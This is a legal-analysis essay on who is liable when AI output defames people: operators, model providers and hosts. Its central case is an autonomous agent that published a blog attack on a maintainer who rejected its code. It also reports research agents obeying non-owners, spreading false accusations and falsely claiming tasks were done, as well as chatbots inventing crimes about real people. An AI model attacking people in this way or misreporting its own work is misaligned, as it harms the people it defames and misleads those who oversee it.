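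Under this theory, an operator who says "I did not read it" comes close to admitting fault. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* advises publishers to check AI output as they would information from any other source, and calls human oversight "critical". A court might expect less checking from a hobbyist than from a newspaper, but it would probably expect some.

The operator's best reply is that nobody could have foreseen the attack, since their soul document was brash but ordinary and told the agent not to be nasty. But a claimant usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The agent's work was to propose changes to strangers and then blog about its day, so it was bound to write about some of them. The operator had also sealed the agent off from their own computer and accounts, so they had evidently considered that it might misbehave, at least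 in ways that would affect them.

Evidence of precautions helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim. According to the law firm Benesch, the Georgia court found no negligence after an expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce errors in its output. The court was unwilling to penalise OpenAI for a problem it was working to solve. MJ Rathbun's operator could point to only one line in a character file, and had no approval step or rule against writing about named people.

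American courts, however, generally don't let a claimant avoid the special rules of defamation by calling the claim something else, such as negligence, because that would greatly weaken the constitutional protection for speech. When the injury is purely reputational, negligence therefore matters mostly as the fault element of a libel claim. Private claimants can rely on it in many states, but Colorado's actual malice rule probably prevents Shambaugh from doing so.

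Operators who set up similar agents now are in a weaker position than this one was. In February an operator could plausibly say they had never heard of an agent attacking someone who rejected its work, but that would be much harder to say after the publicity Shambaugh's case received.

### The comparison with dangerous animals

People have long kept animals that act on their own, and the law developed rules for the damage they do. People don't generally excuse a dog's owner because the dog acted independently. Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, argues in *The New Breed* (2021) that animals are a better guide than humans to thinking about responsibility for machines.

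Under the traditional American rule, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm that its dangerous nature causes, however careful the keeper was. For a domestic animal, the claimant must prove that the keeper knew or had reason to know of an abnormally dangerous tendency. Lawyers often call this the one-bite rule, although other warning signs can be enough without a bite. An operator's failure to read what the agent published is no defense to a strict liability claim, just as a dog owner's absence when the dog bit someone is no defense.

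The domestic rule gives a fairly intuitive result when applied to the events of February. The operator had little warning before 11 February. After that they knew their agent had attacked a stranger, and they left it running for another six days. The comparison would be very strong if the agent had attacked a second maintainer in that time, but it is not known to have done so.

But the animal rules cover physical injury, and American constitutional law prevents judges from simply extending them to libel. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. A later decision may allow strict liability for speech of purely private concern, but a dispute about AI in widely used software is not purely private. Benesch also reads the early AI cases as a sign that courts don't want to make companies strictly liable for false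 statements their models generate. So although an operator's ignorance matters least under strict liability, that theory is also the least likely to succeed in the United States.

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, six weeks before the attack on Shambaugh. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had in mind cases in which chatbots encouraged children to harm themselves. She called it "a simple but powerful guardrail", according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But the section refers to "a harm" without limiting it to physical injury, so it appears to cover damage to a reputation.

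The statute, which Baker Botts describes as "narrow but targeted", removes a defence but does not create a new claim. A person suing for libel in California must still prove every element of the claim, including fault. The section also expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence would remain (California Legislature, 2025).

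Under AB 316, an operator may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but may apparently argue that they could not have foreseen what it would do, and the evidence for both arguments would be much the same. An operator could also offer the lack of any instruction to attack as evidence of their own state of mind. A court would very probably admit it for that purpose, because barring it would come close to the liability without fault that *Gertz* prohibits. AB 316 therefore mainly restricts defendants who would treat the program as a separate wrongdoer, and has much less effect on those who say they did not know what it was doing.

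If Shambaugh sued, AB 316 would probably not apply, since a court would likely use Colorado law. If it did apply, the February operator would count as having "used" AI on any reading of the word, and could not raise the agent's independence as a standalone defence. Shambaugh would still have to prove what the operator knew.

### People and companies that published automated text

Courts have dealt with several defendants who let software write or speak for them. In February 2024 the Regional Court in Kiel, Germany, ruled against a business-information website that compiled its entries automatically from public registers. The software had matched a notice to the wrong firm, and the website reported that the firm was about to be struck off for lack of assets. The website's operator argued that it had played no part in the automated process. The court held the operator directly responsible,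 reasoning that it had deliberately chosen to use the software.

In the same month, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't raise the same free speech problems as libel, but the tribunal rejected the attempt to blame the software as quickly as the court in Kiel had.

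The closest thing to a ruling on an AI with its own social media account also comes from Germany. In September 2025 the Regional Court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. Grok had posted the statement from its X account, and the court held that xAI had adopted the account's content as its own. This supports the operator view, but xAI had also built the model, so the order doesn't show how a court would divide responsibility between a hobbyist and the company whose model the hobbyist uses.

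In the United States, a suit in Montgomery County, Maryland, names Willie L. Laney Jr., who operates the YouTube channel Black Celeb News. According to ABA Journal's *If you can't shake it off, demand it be taken off*, the complaint alleges that he presented the channel as an independent gossip outlet and used an AI-generated female voice to further mask his identity. The claim treats Laney as the speaker and the synthetic voice as part of his disguise. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*, by the investigative journalist Jamie Satterfield (2026), reports that a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case is also testing how the law treats AI-generated content. How useful that case is as a guide for operators will depend on how much a human had to do with the words. A person who prompts a chatbot and posts the answer has chosen to publish that particular text, which the February operator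 says they never did.

Ars Technica's invented quotations belong with these cases. Shambaugh identifies the person who used the AI as the site's senior AI reporter, so the error came from someone who knew the technology well. Legally, Ars Technica might not have been much easier to sue than MJ Rathbun's operator. A reporter who believes that quotations are real does not have actual malice, and an invented quotation is defamatory only if it damages the person it is attributed to. But Shambaugh did not need to sue, because the site had editors he could write to, and it retracted the article.

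By early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on whether an independent operator is liable for a libel that an autonomous agent wrote and posted without human review. Walters and Robby Starbuck each sued the company that made the chatbot. An opinion from the Delaware Courts describes Starbuck's complaint, which was against Google. Lawyers who say that operators are clearly liable, or clearly not liable, are predicting how a court would rule.

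### Missing intent, missing money and hijacked agents

Opponents of the operator view can fairly object that the February operator did not intend to hurt anyone. Defamation does not require intent to harm, but the objection is stronger where the claimant must prove actual malice. That standard, like the English test for publishers, gives operators a reason not to read what their agents write. States could reduce this problem for private claimants because *Gertz* allows them to make negligence the standard, though Colorado chose a stricter rule. They cannot do the same for public figures, even though an unsupervised agent can defame them just as easily.

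A libel suit can cost more than a hobbyist operator owns, and a lawyer who expects to be paid out of the damages will look for a richer defendant. This is a reason to consider other defendants as well, but it doesn't show that the operator isn't responsible. An uninsured driver who causes a crash is still liable for it. An operator with no savings can also delete a post and publish a correction, which many claimants want more than damages. All of this assumes that the claimant can find the operator, which Shambaugh never did.

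The operator view is hardest to defend when someone else has manipulated the agent. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents email accounts, memory that lasted between sessions and access to Discord, a chat service, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to people who impersonated the owner. In one of the eleven case studies, a false accusation spread within a community of agents. An operator has a much better excuse when an outsider tricked the agent into publishing a libel than when the agent acted on the operator's own instructions.

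In such a case the outsider is the natural defendant. A person who feeds an agent an accusation they know to be false, intending the agent to pass it on, has published the statement through a tool and with actual malice. The operator might still be negligent for connecting an easily manipulated program to the public internet. A third party's deliberate wrongdoing often breaks the chain of causation, but usually not when the defendant was careless precisely because they failed to guard against that risk, and *Agents of Chaos* makes this risk easier to foresee. Under AB 316, an operator could present evidence of the outsider's share of the fault.

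An operator who claims that an outsider hijacked the agent should have to provide some evidence, since the operator is generally the only person who has the agent's full logs. The agent's own account is not enough. In several of the case studies, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. Such false reports are also a problem for anyone who supervises an agent mainly by asking it what it has been doing, as the February operator did. Other users of Moltbook could have influenced MJ Rathbun, but nobody has produced evidence that an outsider prompted the attack on Shambaugh, and the operator did not blame one.

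## The view that the AI company is the speaker

MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous and may have had no money to pay damages. The companies whose models wrote the agent's posts are much easier to find and more likely to be able to pay. They also decide, through training and filters, what their models will write about real people. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that chatbots increasingly cause real harm and that American courts should hold the companies behind them accountable.

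Relying on operators to check posts works only if they do so. An AI company that retrains a model or adds a filter changes what every agent using that model will write, including agents whose operators are careless or impossible to find.

However, American libel law also requires the company to have been at fault. Most of the argument is about how a claimant could prove fault when no employee saw the statement.

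### Liability after a complaint

The best-known answer comes from Eugene Volokh's article *Large Libel Models?* (2023). A newspaper can't escape liability for a false accusation by warning that some of its stories may be wrong, and Volokh sees no reason to treat an AI company more leniently. The company also can't blame an outside author, since its own program wrote the accusation. But when a model makes up a fraud conviction, nobody at the company knows that the statement exists, let alone that it is false.

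Volokh argues that this changes once the victim complains. Suppose a woman sends the company a transcript in which its model accuses her of a crime, and shows that she has no criminal record. If the company takes no reasonable steps and the model repeats the accusation to another user, the company is publishing something its staff know to be false. That would meet even the actual malice standard. The company can't delete the sentence, because the model generates each answer anew, but it can screen answers before users see them. For example, ChatGPT for a time broke off whenever it was about to produce the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had been to prison. The filter was crude, since it also blocked answers about anyone else with that name.

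Volokh would also let private individuals sue for negligence without complaining first. A company might be negligent, for instance, if its model put words in quotation marks and the system didn't check whether anyone had written them.

### The product-design argument

Some scholars would go further and treat the model as a defective product. Nina Brown proposes this in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), partly because fault is hard to prove in these cases. Under the usual American test for a design defect, a claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant does not have to show that anyone at the company knew about a particular sentence.

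Product liability suits AI systems in some ways. A claimant could point to a quotation check, or to training that makes a model decline to compile a personal attack on a private individual, and ask why the company left it out. But product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage, and most courts would not extend it to harm to reputation alone. Courts have also been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. The court suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different.

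The American case most favorable to this argument is a lawsuit Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI and Google after her teenage son, who had become obsessed with a chatbot, killed himself. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead because the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that constitutional free-speech protections barred it. Conway also allowed product liability claims about the app's design. The companies later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed those rulings.

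A design claim over a libel would also conflict with the rule in *Gertz* against liability without fault, so it would probably survive only as a kind of negligence claim.

### The American cases so far

Some early suits ended without a court ruling on any of this. In 2023 Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. A federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of use. Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the 6 January attack on the Capitol, and they settled that August, according to Particle News' *Robby Starbuck sues Google alleging AI defamed him with fabricated crimes*.

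*Walters v. OpenAI* reached a judgment. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit over firearms. After several failed attempts, it produced the false accusation against Walters, which Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) describes as one of fraud and embezzlement. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Casongranted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI. It had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate, according to the order as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

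To show actual malice, Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. Knowing that a model sometimes invents things therefore did not count as knowing that a specific sentence was probably false. Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a company ignores a complaint.

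Starbuck's suit against Google does raise that question. The judge's opinion, Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. According to these statements, women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, he had stalked an ex-wife who does not exist, and he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them are true. Starbuck had been complaining publicly since December 2023, when a Google employee began corresponding with him. Two months later she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. He later sent two letters, which reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements.

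On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, largely for procedural reasons. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the facts in the complaint and considers only whether the claimant could conceivably win. Adams had not seen the two letters, but they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, who might then have done nothing. She distinguished *Walters* because that case was decided after both sides had gathered evidence. The opinion also doesn't decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can. The ruling was a smaller defeat for Google than news coverage suggested, although Google may now have to hand over internal records.

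James Keene's suit in Illinois resembles Starbuck's. Keene went to prison on drug charges and later worked undercover for the FBI to get a confession from a suspected serial killer. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The system had probably confused him with the suspect. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Google had pointed to a warning that its AI "may include mistakes", but the two sides disputed whether it had appeared, and Durkin would not resolve that on a motion to dismiss.

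Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint Keene filed on 14 October. He says he complained to Google three times in May and June 2025, that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error", and that false statements kept appearing until late September 2026. Some of the later statements are closer to the truth, such as an overview that exaggerated a real conviction by calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". A court may find that less damaging than an invented murder. The court is treating Keene as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice, and the apology may be his best evidence that somebody at Google knew about the false statements.

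Wolf River Electric may have the strongest claim. Google's AI Overview stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. Wolf River can point to cancelled contracts, and it is probably a private figure, so it may need to prove only negligence. Google moved the suit from state to federal court, and the two sides then argued over which court should hear it. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the substance of the claim.

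As of late 2025, no American court had awarded damages against an AI company over a chatbot's false statement, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That still seems to be true a year later.

### The Munich ruling

The German injunction against Google in May 2026 went much further than any of these rulings. The regional court in Munich heard a complaint from a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the publisher's name into the search box, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described a company that lured customers into subscriptions and kept changing its name. The source it listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning didn't mention either claimant.

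Google relied on the protection that German and European law gives to search engines. As UTS (2026) explains, a search engine that passively lists other people's content is liable only if it fails to act after being notified of an obvious violation. The court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to accept responsibility for the results. The claimants sought an injunction, which does not require fault under German law. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

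The court also gave a reason that is relevant to AI agents. It said the publishers could not have sued the linked websites, because those websites had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the court reasoned, people would have no effective protection against an AI-generated falsehood that takes some work to disprove.

Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Other German judges may not follow it. Four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin declined to attribute AI search summaries to the search engine's operator, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. That case involved trademarks and unfair competition, but Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) considers the Berlin approach a better fit with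 European internet law. Google told DW that it would appeal the Munich ruling (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*), and no appeal decision seems to have been published by early December 2026.

### Whether a complaint gives a company knowledge

Unlike the Munich publishers, the American claimants must prove fault, and Starbuck and Keene both rely mainly on having told Google about the problem. They have a good argument that the company's knowledge should be judged on the day the chatbot repeats an accusation, because each repetition after a complaint publishes it again to a new reader. In *Sullivan*, by contrast, the newspaper had already printed the words when it failed to retract them.

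But a complaint doesn't prove that a statement is false, since people also deny true accusations. In *Harte-Hanks*, the Supreme Court accepted that a denial alone hardly alerts a careful reporter to an error. A reporter usually has a source to weigh against the denial, however, whereas Starbuck alleges that Google's AI made up its sources. A company that looked for the records behind an invented conviction would find none, and would then struggle to maintain that it had no serious doubts.

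To prove malice, a claimant has to show what the people responsible for the publication knew. In *Sullivan*, articles in the newspaper's own files contradicted the advertisement it had printed, but this did not prove malice. Google argued that Starbuck's letters had gone to its lawyers rather than to the engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams was not convinced that the legal department fell outside the responsible group, since building and managing such tools is "certainly a team effort". This seems right as a matter of policy, because otherwise a company could protect itself by keeping the people who read complaints from speaking to those who can change the model.

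The hardest problem for claimants may be that models don't repeat themselves exactly. A company that knows its model falsely calls a man a stalker doesn't necessarily know that the model will accuse him of a shooting next week. The 22 statements about Starbuck range from accusations of sex crimes to claims that he lied about military service, and Adams did not know which of them, if any, Starbuck's letters had mentioned. A filter for one accusation would miss most of the others, and a filter for his name would stop users from asking about him at all. No court has yet held that after several unrelated false claims about the same person, a company knows its model is unreliable about him and is reckless if it carries on, but a court could reasonably say so.

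Google did fix the problem in Munich. After the publishers complained, its overviews began to warn readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company of a similar name. But the fix took a while. Google answered an email to one address only by referring the sender to an online form, and a similar text was still appearing eight days after the first complaint.

### A chatbot's statements about its maker

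Starbuck also cites output from Google's AI as evidence. He says it included an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and a statement that the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly call its AI a habitual liar and then ask the court to believe its confession. Google also suggested that manipulative questions had produced the output.

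Adams let both statements count at this stage. The number of users helped Starbuck show publication, because she could infer from it that other people had received the false claims. The supposed confession helped him show malice. Adams thought the system might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. She called this theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

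The statements are very weak evidence of what actually happened. A language model produces a plausible continuation of a conversation. It can't look up how many people received a particular answer unless the company has connected it to the relevant records, and its training doesn't give it the minutes of any meeting at which executives might have decided whom to target. An exact seven-digit figure is the sort of detail that a model makes up, and a chatbot is fairly likely to produce a confession after a user has spent an hour accusing it of bias. Google's logs and its employees' emails would be much better evidence on both points, and they probably won't support the confession. They may come out in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents.

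### How the companies reply

Companies usually begin with their disclaimers. According to Mealey's' *Google* (2026), Google argued in a January 2026 brief in Keene's case that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because the overviews carry disclaimers. That argument is awkward for a company that offers the overviews as answers to people's questions. The Munich court similarly reasoned that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every linked page themselves. Inforrm expects that disclaimers may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more. *Walters* remains the best authority for the companies, but Riehl, the reader in that case, was unusually well warned.

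Another reply is that the user is responsible. After Starbuck sued, Google's spokesman José Castañeda said "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading". That is a fair answer to someone who works hard to extract a libel about themselves and then sues, but not to Keene, who says other people saw the same or similar results, or to the Munich publishers, since Google's own search box had suggested the damaging word.

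Free speech is a more serious objection, though mostly an indirect one. American libel law already includes constitutional protections, such as the actual malice requirement, and an AI company benefits from them like any other defendant. The Munich court gave little weight to Google's own interest in free expression, because an algorithm had generated the opinion and nobody at Google held it. But users also have an interest in reading about powerful people. If a complaint is enough to create a risk of liability, a politician who really was convicted of a crime can complain too, and a cautious company may block the subject. Requiring complainants to supply evidence would reduce this danger, though someone at the company would still have to assess the evidence.

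The companies also argue that nobody can check every output, which is true of human reviewers. A service that gave 100 million answers a day and defamed someone in one of every 100,000 would produce a thousand libels daily. Google argued at the Munich hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the court found that it had offered nothing to support this. The judges thought Google could at least compare each overview with the pages it was based on, using automated controls if necessary. American negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a company that takes real precautions, as the court found OpenAI had in *Walters*, faces less risk of liability than the companies' argument suggests.

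### From chatbots to agents

In all these cases a company answered a user through its own service. MJ Rathbun's model providers instead sent text to a program on someone else's machine, which posted it on GitHub. A provider can therefore reasonably argue that its customer did the publishing, but this defence is incomplete. Under American law, a person who supplies a defamatory statement can be liable when others repeat it, if the repetition was foreseeable. A news agency, for example, can't avoid responsibility for a false story on the ground that only its subscribers printed it. A request to draft a blog post about a named person makes publication quite foreseeable. A provider that saw only a request to summarise someone's GitHub history would have a much better defence.

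Volokh's argument about complaints does little for the victim of a single attack. On 11 February no one had told any model provider that MJ Rathbun was about to write about Shambaugh, and *Walters* suggests that general knowledge of what agents sometimes do would not be enough. Shambaugh could have complained the next day, but he didn't know which company to write to, because the operator had been switching between models. Even the right company could not have removed the post from GitHub. At most it could have cut off the operator's account or stopped its model from writing more about him, which would have helped if the attacks had continued.

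Disclaimers protect AI companies less when an agent publishes content than when a chatbot answers its user. Riehl saw ChatGPT's warnings because he was using ChatGPT. People who read an agent's blog have not agreed to the model provider's terms, and they see its warnings only if the operator copies them onto the page. An arbitration clause like the one that ended Battle's suit would not normally bind someone who was never the provider's customer.

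The reply that users are responsible, on the other hand, becomes stronger, because an operator usually shapes an agent far more than a user shapes a chatbot. German copyright law offers a possible way to divide the blame. In *LG München I (2025)*, a ruling against OpenAI over song lyrics, the court held that whoever runs a language model is liable for its infringing outputs because that party controls them, although control can pass to a user who provokes the output. Simple prompts did not count as provocation. MJ Rathbun's file included encouragement to stand its ground but no instruction to attack anyone, so the provider might remain responsible under this reasoning. The comparison is limited, because OpenAI's model had memorised the lyrics in training, whereas the agent had just collected the material for its accusations against Shambaugh.

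An automated check like the one the Munich court had in mind might also work for some agents. MJ Rathbun sent the results of its research to a model as text before the post was finished, so a provider's filter could in principle have compared the accusations with the evidence. The filter would have caught invented events more easily than unfair opinions, and most of the February post was opinion. Such a check would be harder when the work is split between several companies' models, as it was here.

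Downloaded models are the hardest case, because the developer can't see what people do with the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Starbuck's complaint includes Gemma, a model whose weights Google releases and which Google has stressed is distinct from the Gemini app. In late 2025 Google withdrew Gemma from one of its own websites after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a rape allegation against her. The withdrawal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Since a developer can't block output from those copies after a complaint, only the design argument is left, and a developer can often answer it by showing that someone modified the model after its release, for instance to stop it from refusing requests. The German copyright ruling would not help much either, since the operator of a downloaded model is usually a hobbyist rather than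 the developer.

The chatbot rulings therefore apply best to agents that a company runs itself, where the company can see both the research and the finished post.

### Proposed legislation

Congress could change this. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer. That description fits the attack on Shambaugh better than anything in existing law, since he had no connection to any of the model providers and nobody at those companies intended what happened. This liability would also give developers a reason to worry about the first attack as well as those that follow a complaint.

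The Act would be difficult to apply to libel because the limits set in *Gertz* bind Congress as well as the states. It could apply more freely to agents that delete files, break into accounts or harass people. A claimant would still need to find out which developer's model had acted, and developers of downloadable models would object that they were paying for conduct they could neither see nor stop. The Act is still a draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

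In July 2026, Delaware officials announced a different approach, a plan for a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that AI runs autonomously, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions. An injured person would have a legal entity to sue. Whether it could pay would depend on how much money its founders were required to put into it, and the people who built it might argue that only the firm was liable.

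## The view that the host should answer

A person who can't identify an agent's operator or the developer of its model can still see which website is hosting the content. Shambaugh knew that GitHub was hosting the attack on him, even though he wrote that such attacks come with "zero traceability". GitHub has a legal department and a complaints form, and its staff can take a page down within hours without finding out who wrote it.

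Removal also comes much sooner than damages would. A host can notice that one account has attacked several people, even if each of them knows only about their own case.

A host can delete only its own copy, and an agent can post again elsewhere, perhaps with a company that ignores complaints. MJ Rathbun used a free service from GitHub, a well-known American company, so the case is an easy one for this view. Even so, American law gave Shambaugh almost no way to make GitHub act.

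### GitHub's rules for machine accounts

On paper, GitHub already requires a responsible human. Under its terms of service effective 27 April 2026, "You must be a human to create an Account", and bots may not register themselves. But the terms allow "machine accounts", used only for automated tasks, and each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one. An individual must set up the machine account, accept the terms on its behalf, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what it does. Several people may direct it, but "the owner of the Account is ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". This rule is years older than OpenClaw, so it applied in February too.

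An agent's own account complies with the sign-up rules if a person registered it. If the agent registered it, the account breaks the rules, but the operator still counts as a user because the definition includes anyone who "directs the use of the Account". Shambaugh is not a party to this contract and probably couldn't sue under it. Still, an operator who had accepted those terms would find it awkward to argue later that nobody was responsible for the agent.

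GitHub verifies much less than it demands. A real name is optional unless the user pays or signs up for an organisation. A new user enters a code sent to their email address and usually solves a puzzle meant to stop bots. GitHub also requires many code contributors to use two-factor authentication, which an app can provide. An operator with a throwaway email address can pass all these checks, which establish that somebody controls an inbox and a device but not who that person is. The terms don't commit GitHub to confirming that a machine account has a human owner.

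The terms also let GitHub remove content that breaks the law or its policies, but they don't guarantee the target a decision or set a deadline. Copyright owners get a dedicated form, and GitHub commits to closing the accounts of repeat infringers. If the agent had illustrated its post with a photograph Shambaugh had taken, he would have had more power to get the photograph removed than the accusations.

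### Section 230, step by step

Most of that difference comes from Section 230, a provision of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 that does not apply to copyright. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), online services are generally not liable for information another person provided but can be liable for information they developed themselves. Congress was reacting to cases such as *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court treated a service as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them. Such rulings gave services a reason not to moderate at all.

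A court first asks whether the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service". The definition in *47 USCS § 230* covers any service that gives multiple users access to a server, so GitHub qualifies. The court then asks whether the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, which a libel claim always does. Finally, it asks whether the information came from "another information content provider", meaning a different "person or entity" at least partly responsible for creating or developing it. If the answer to all three is yes, the claim fails.

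Complaining to the host does not change this. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone had posted advertisements that listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number and offered T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to act. A federal appeals court held that suing a service for ignoring a complaint still treats it as a publisher. GitHub is therefore better protected than the tavern owners in *Hellar v. Bianco*, who could be liable once someone had complained.

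A person who wins a case against the author may still be unable to get the content removed. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had obtained a judgment that online reviews were defamatory and an order to remove them, but California's Supreme Court held that Yelp did not have to obey the order.

### Whether an unknown operator is another "person or entity"

*Social Links*, from the law firm Morrison & Foerster, uses Moltbook to illustrate a possible gap in Section 230. The statute protects a host from liability for content from another provider, and it defines a provider as a person or entity. Software is neither, so if nobody else created an agent's post, there may be no other provider, and the host would lose its protection.

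This is a weak argument against GitHub. Anonymity doesn't matter, since nobody identified the person who posted the advertisements in *Zeran* either. The other provider also needs only partial responsibility for the content. A court could decide that this provider was MJ Rathbun's operator or a company that trained the model, and neither is GitHub. An agent that kept running after its operator died would be a harder case, though a person would still have set it up.

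Reason, an American magazine, considers whether a chatbot could itself be the separate provider. Volokh warned that giving AI companies immunity for libellous output would leave the injured person with nobody to sue. Jess Miers, another law professor, denies that chatbots are autonomous actors and describes them as systems that reflect their developers' intentions. That description seems to fit a company's own chatbot better than an agent whose character file an unknown person wrote. The outcome for GitHub would be the same whether the provider was the agent or somebody else, but the target needs a provider who can pay damages.

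Section 230 also protects users, which might help the operator. The digital rights group EFF gives the example of people who forward other people's emails. An operator could similarly argue that the model company created the words and the operator only passed them on. This argument ought to fail if the operator shaped the agent's character and assignments, because that is arguably part of developing what it writes. It would be more plausible from someone who gave an unmodified agent a one-line instruction. No court appears to have ruled on it.

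### When the host's own model wrote the words

Section 230 is much less useful to a company that both runs the site and supplies the model. In *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, Villanueva (2026) argues that X has its strongest claim to immunity when a user makes a fake image with an outside tool and posts it, but that if a user asks Grok whether the image is real, the answer is new information from the company's own system. Villanueva draws an analogy to *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which a federal appeals court let claims proceed because the defendant had allegedly created the errors itself when it processed public records.

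As of February 2026, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI, according to the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*. If one did, Google would have a much stronger defense in the suits against it.

GitHub can be a creator of content or only its host, depending on what it supplies. If Copilot, the AI assistant it sells, had written the attack, GitHub would probably count as at least a part-creator. But it supplied MJ Rathbun with only an account, storage and a web server. Moltbook also looks closer to a host, since Morrison & Foerster describe its agents as built on external models. A site that built and deployed its own agents would be more exposed to liability.

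### Rulings and bills in 2026

The main ruling of the year made Section 230 more expensive to rely on without narrowing what it covers. On 10 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok in litigation over social media addiction. The opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, describes Section 230 as a defence to liability rather than an immunity from being sued. A host that fails to get a case dismissed at the start must therefore usually wait until the case ends to appeal. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Section 230 barred the claims.

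Massachusetts' highest court did decide that question in a similar suit in April. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the claims survived because the alleged harm came from Instagram's design rather than from what people posted. Someone in Shambaugh's position might similarly argue that GitHub negligently allows machine accounts without checking for an owner. But his injury came from what the agent wrote, so a court would probably treat the negligence claim as a libel claim.

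In a Supreme Court brief supporting two plaintiffs who accused Twitter of leaving child sexual abuse material online, Senator Josh Hawley (2026) argued that Congress meant to keep the old distinction between publishers and distributors. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable once it knows or has reason to know what it is distributing, so a complaint could make a host liable under this rule. The court declined to hear the case on 18 May, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026). That left Twitter's protection in place without endorsing it. In August Meta (2026) asked the court to decide whether Section 230 covers editorial decisions about how to publish other people's material.

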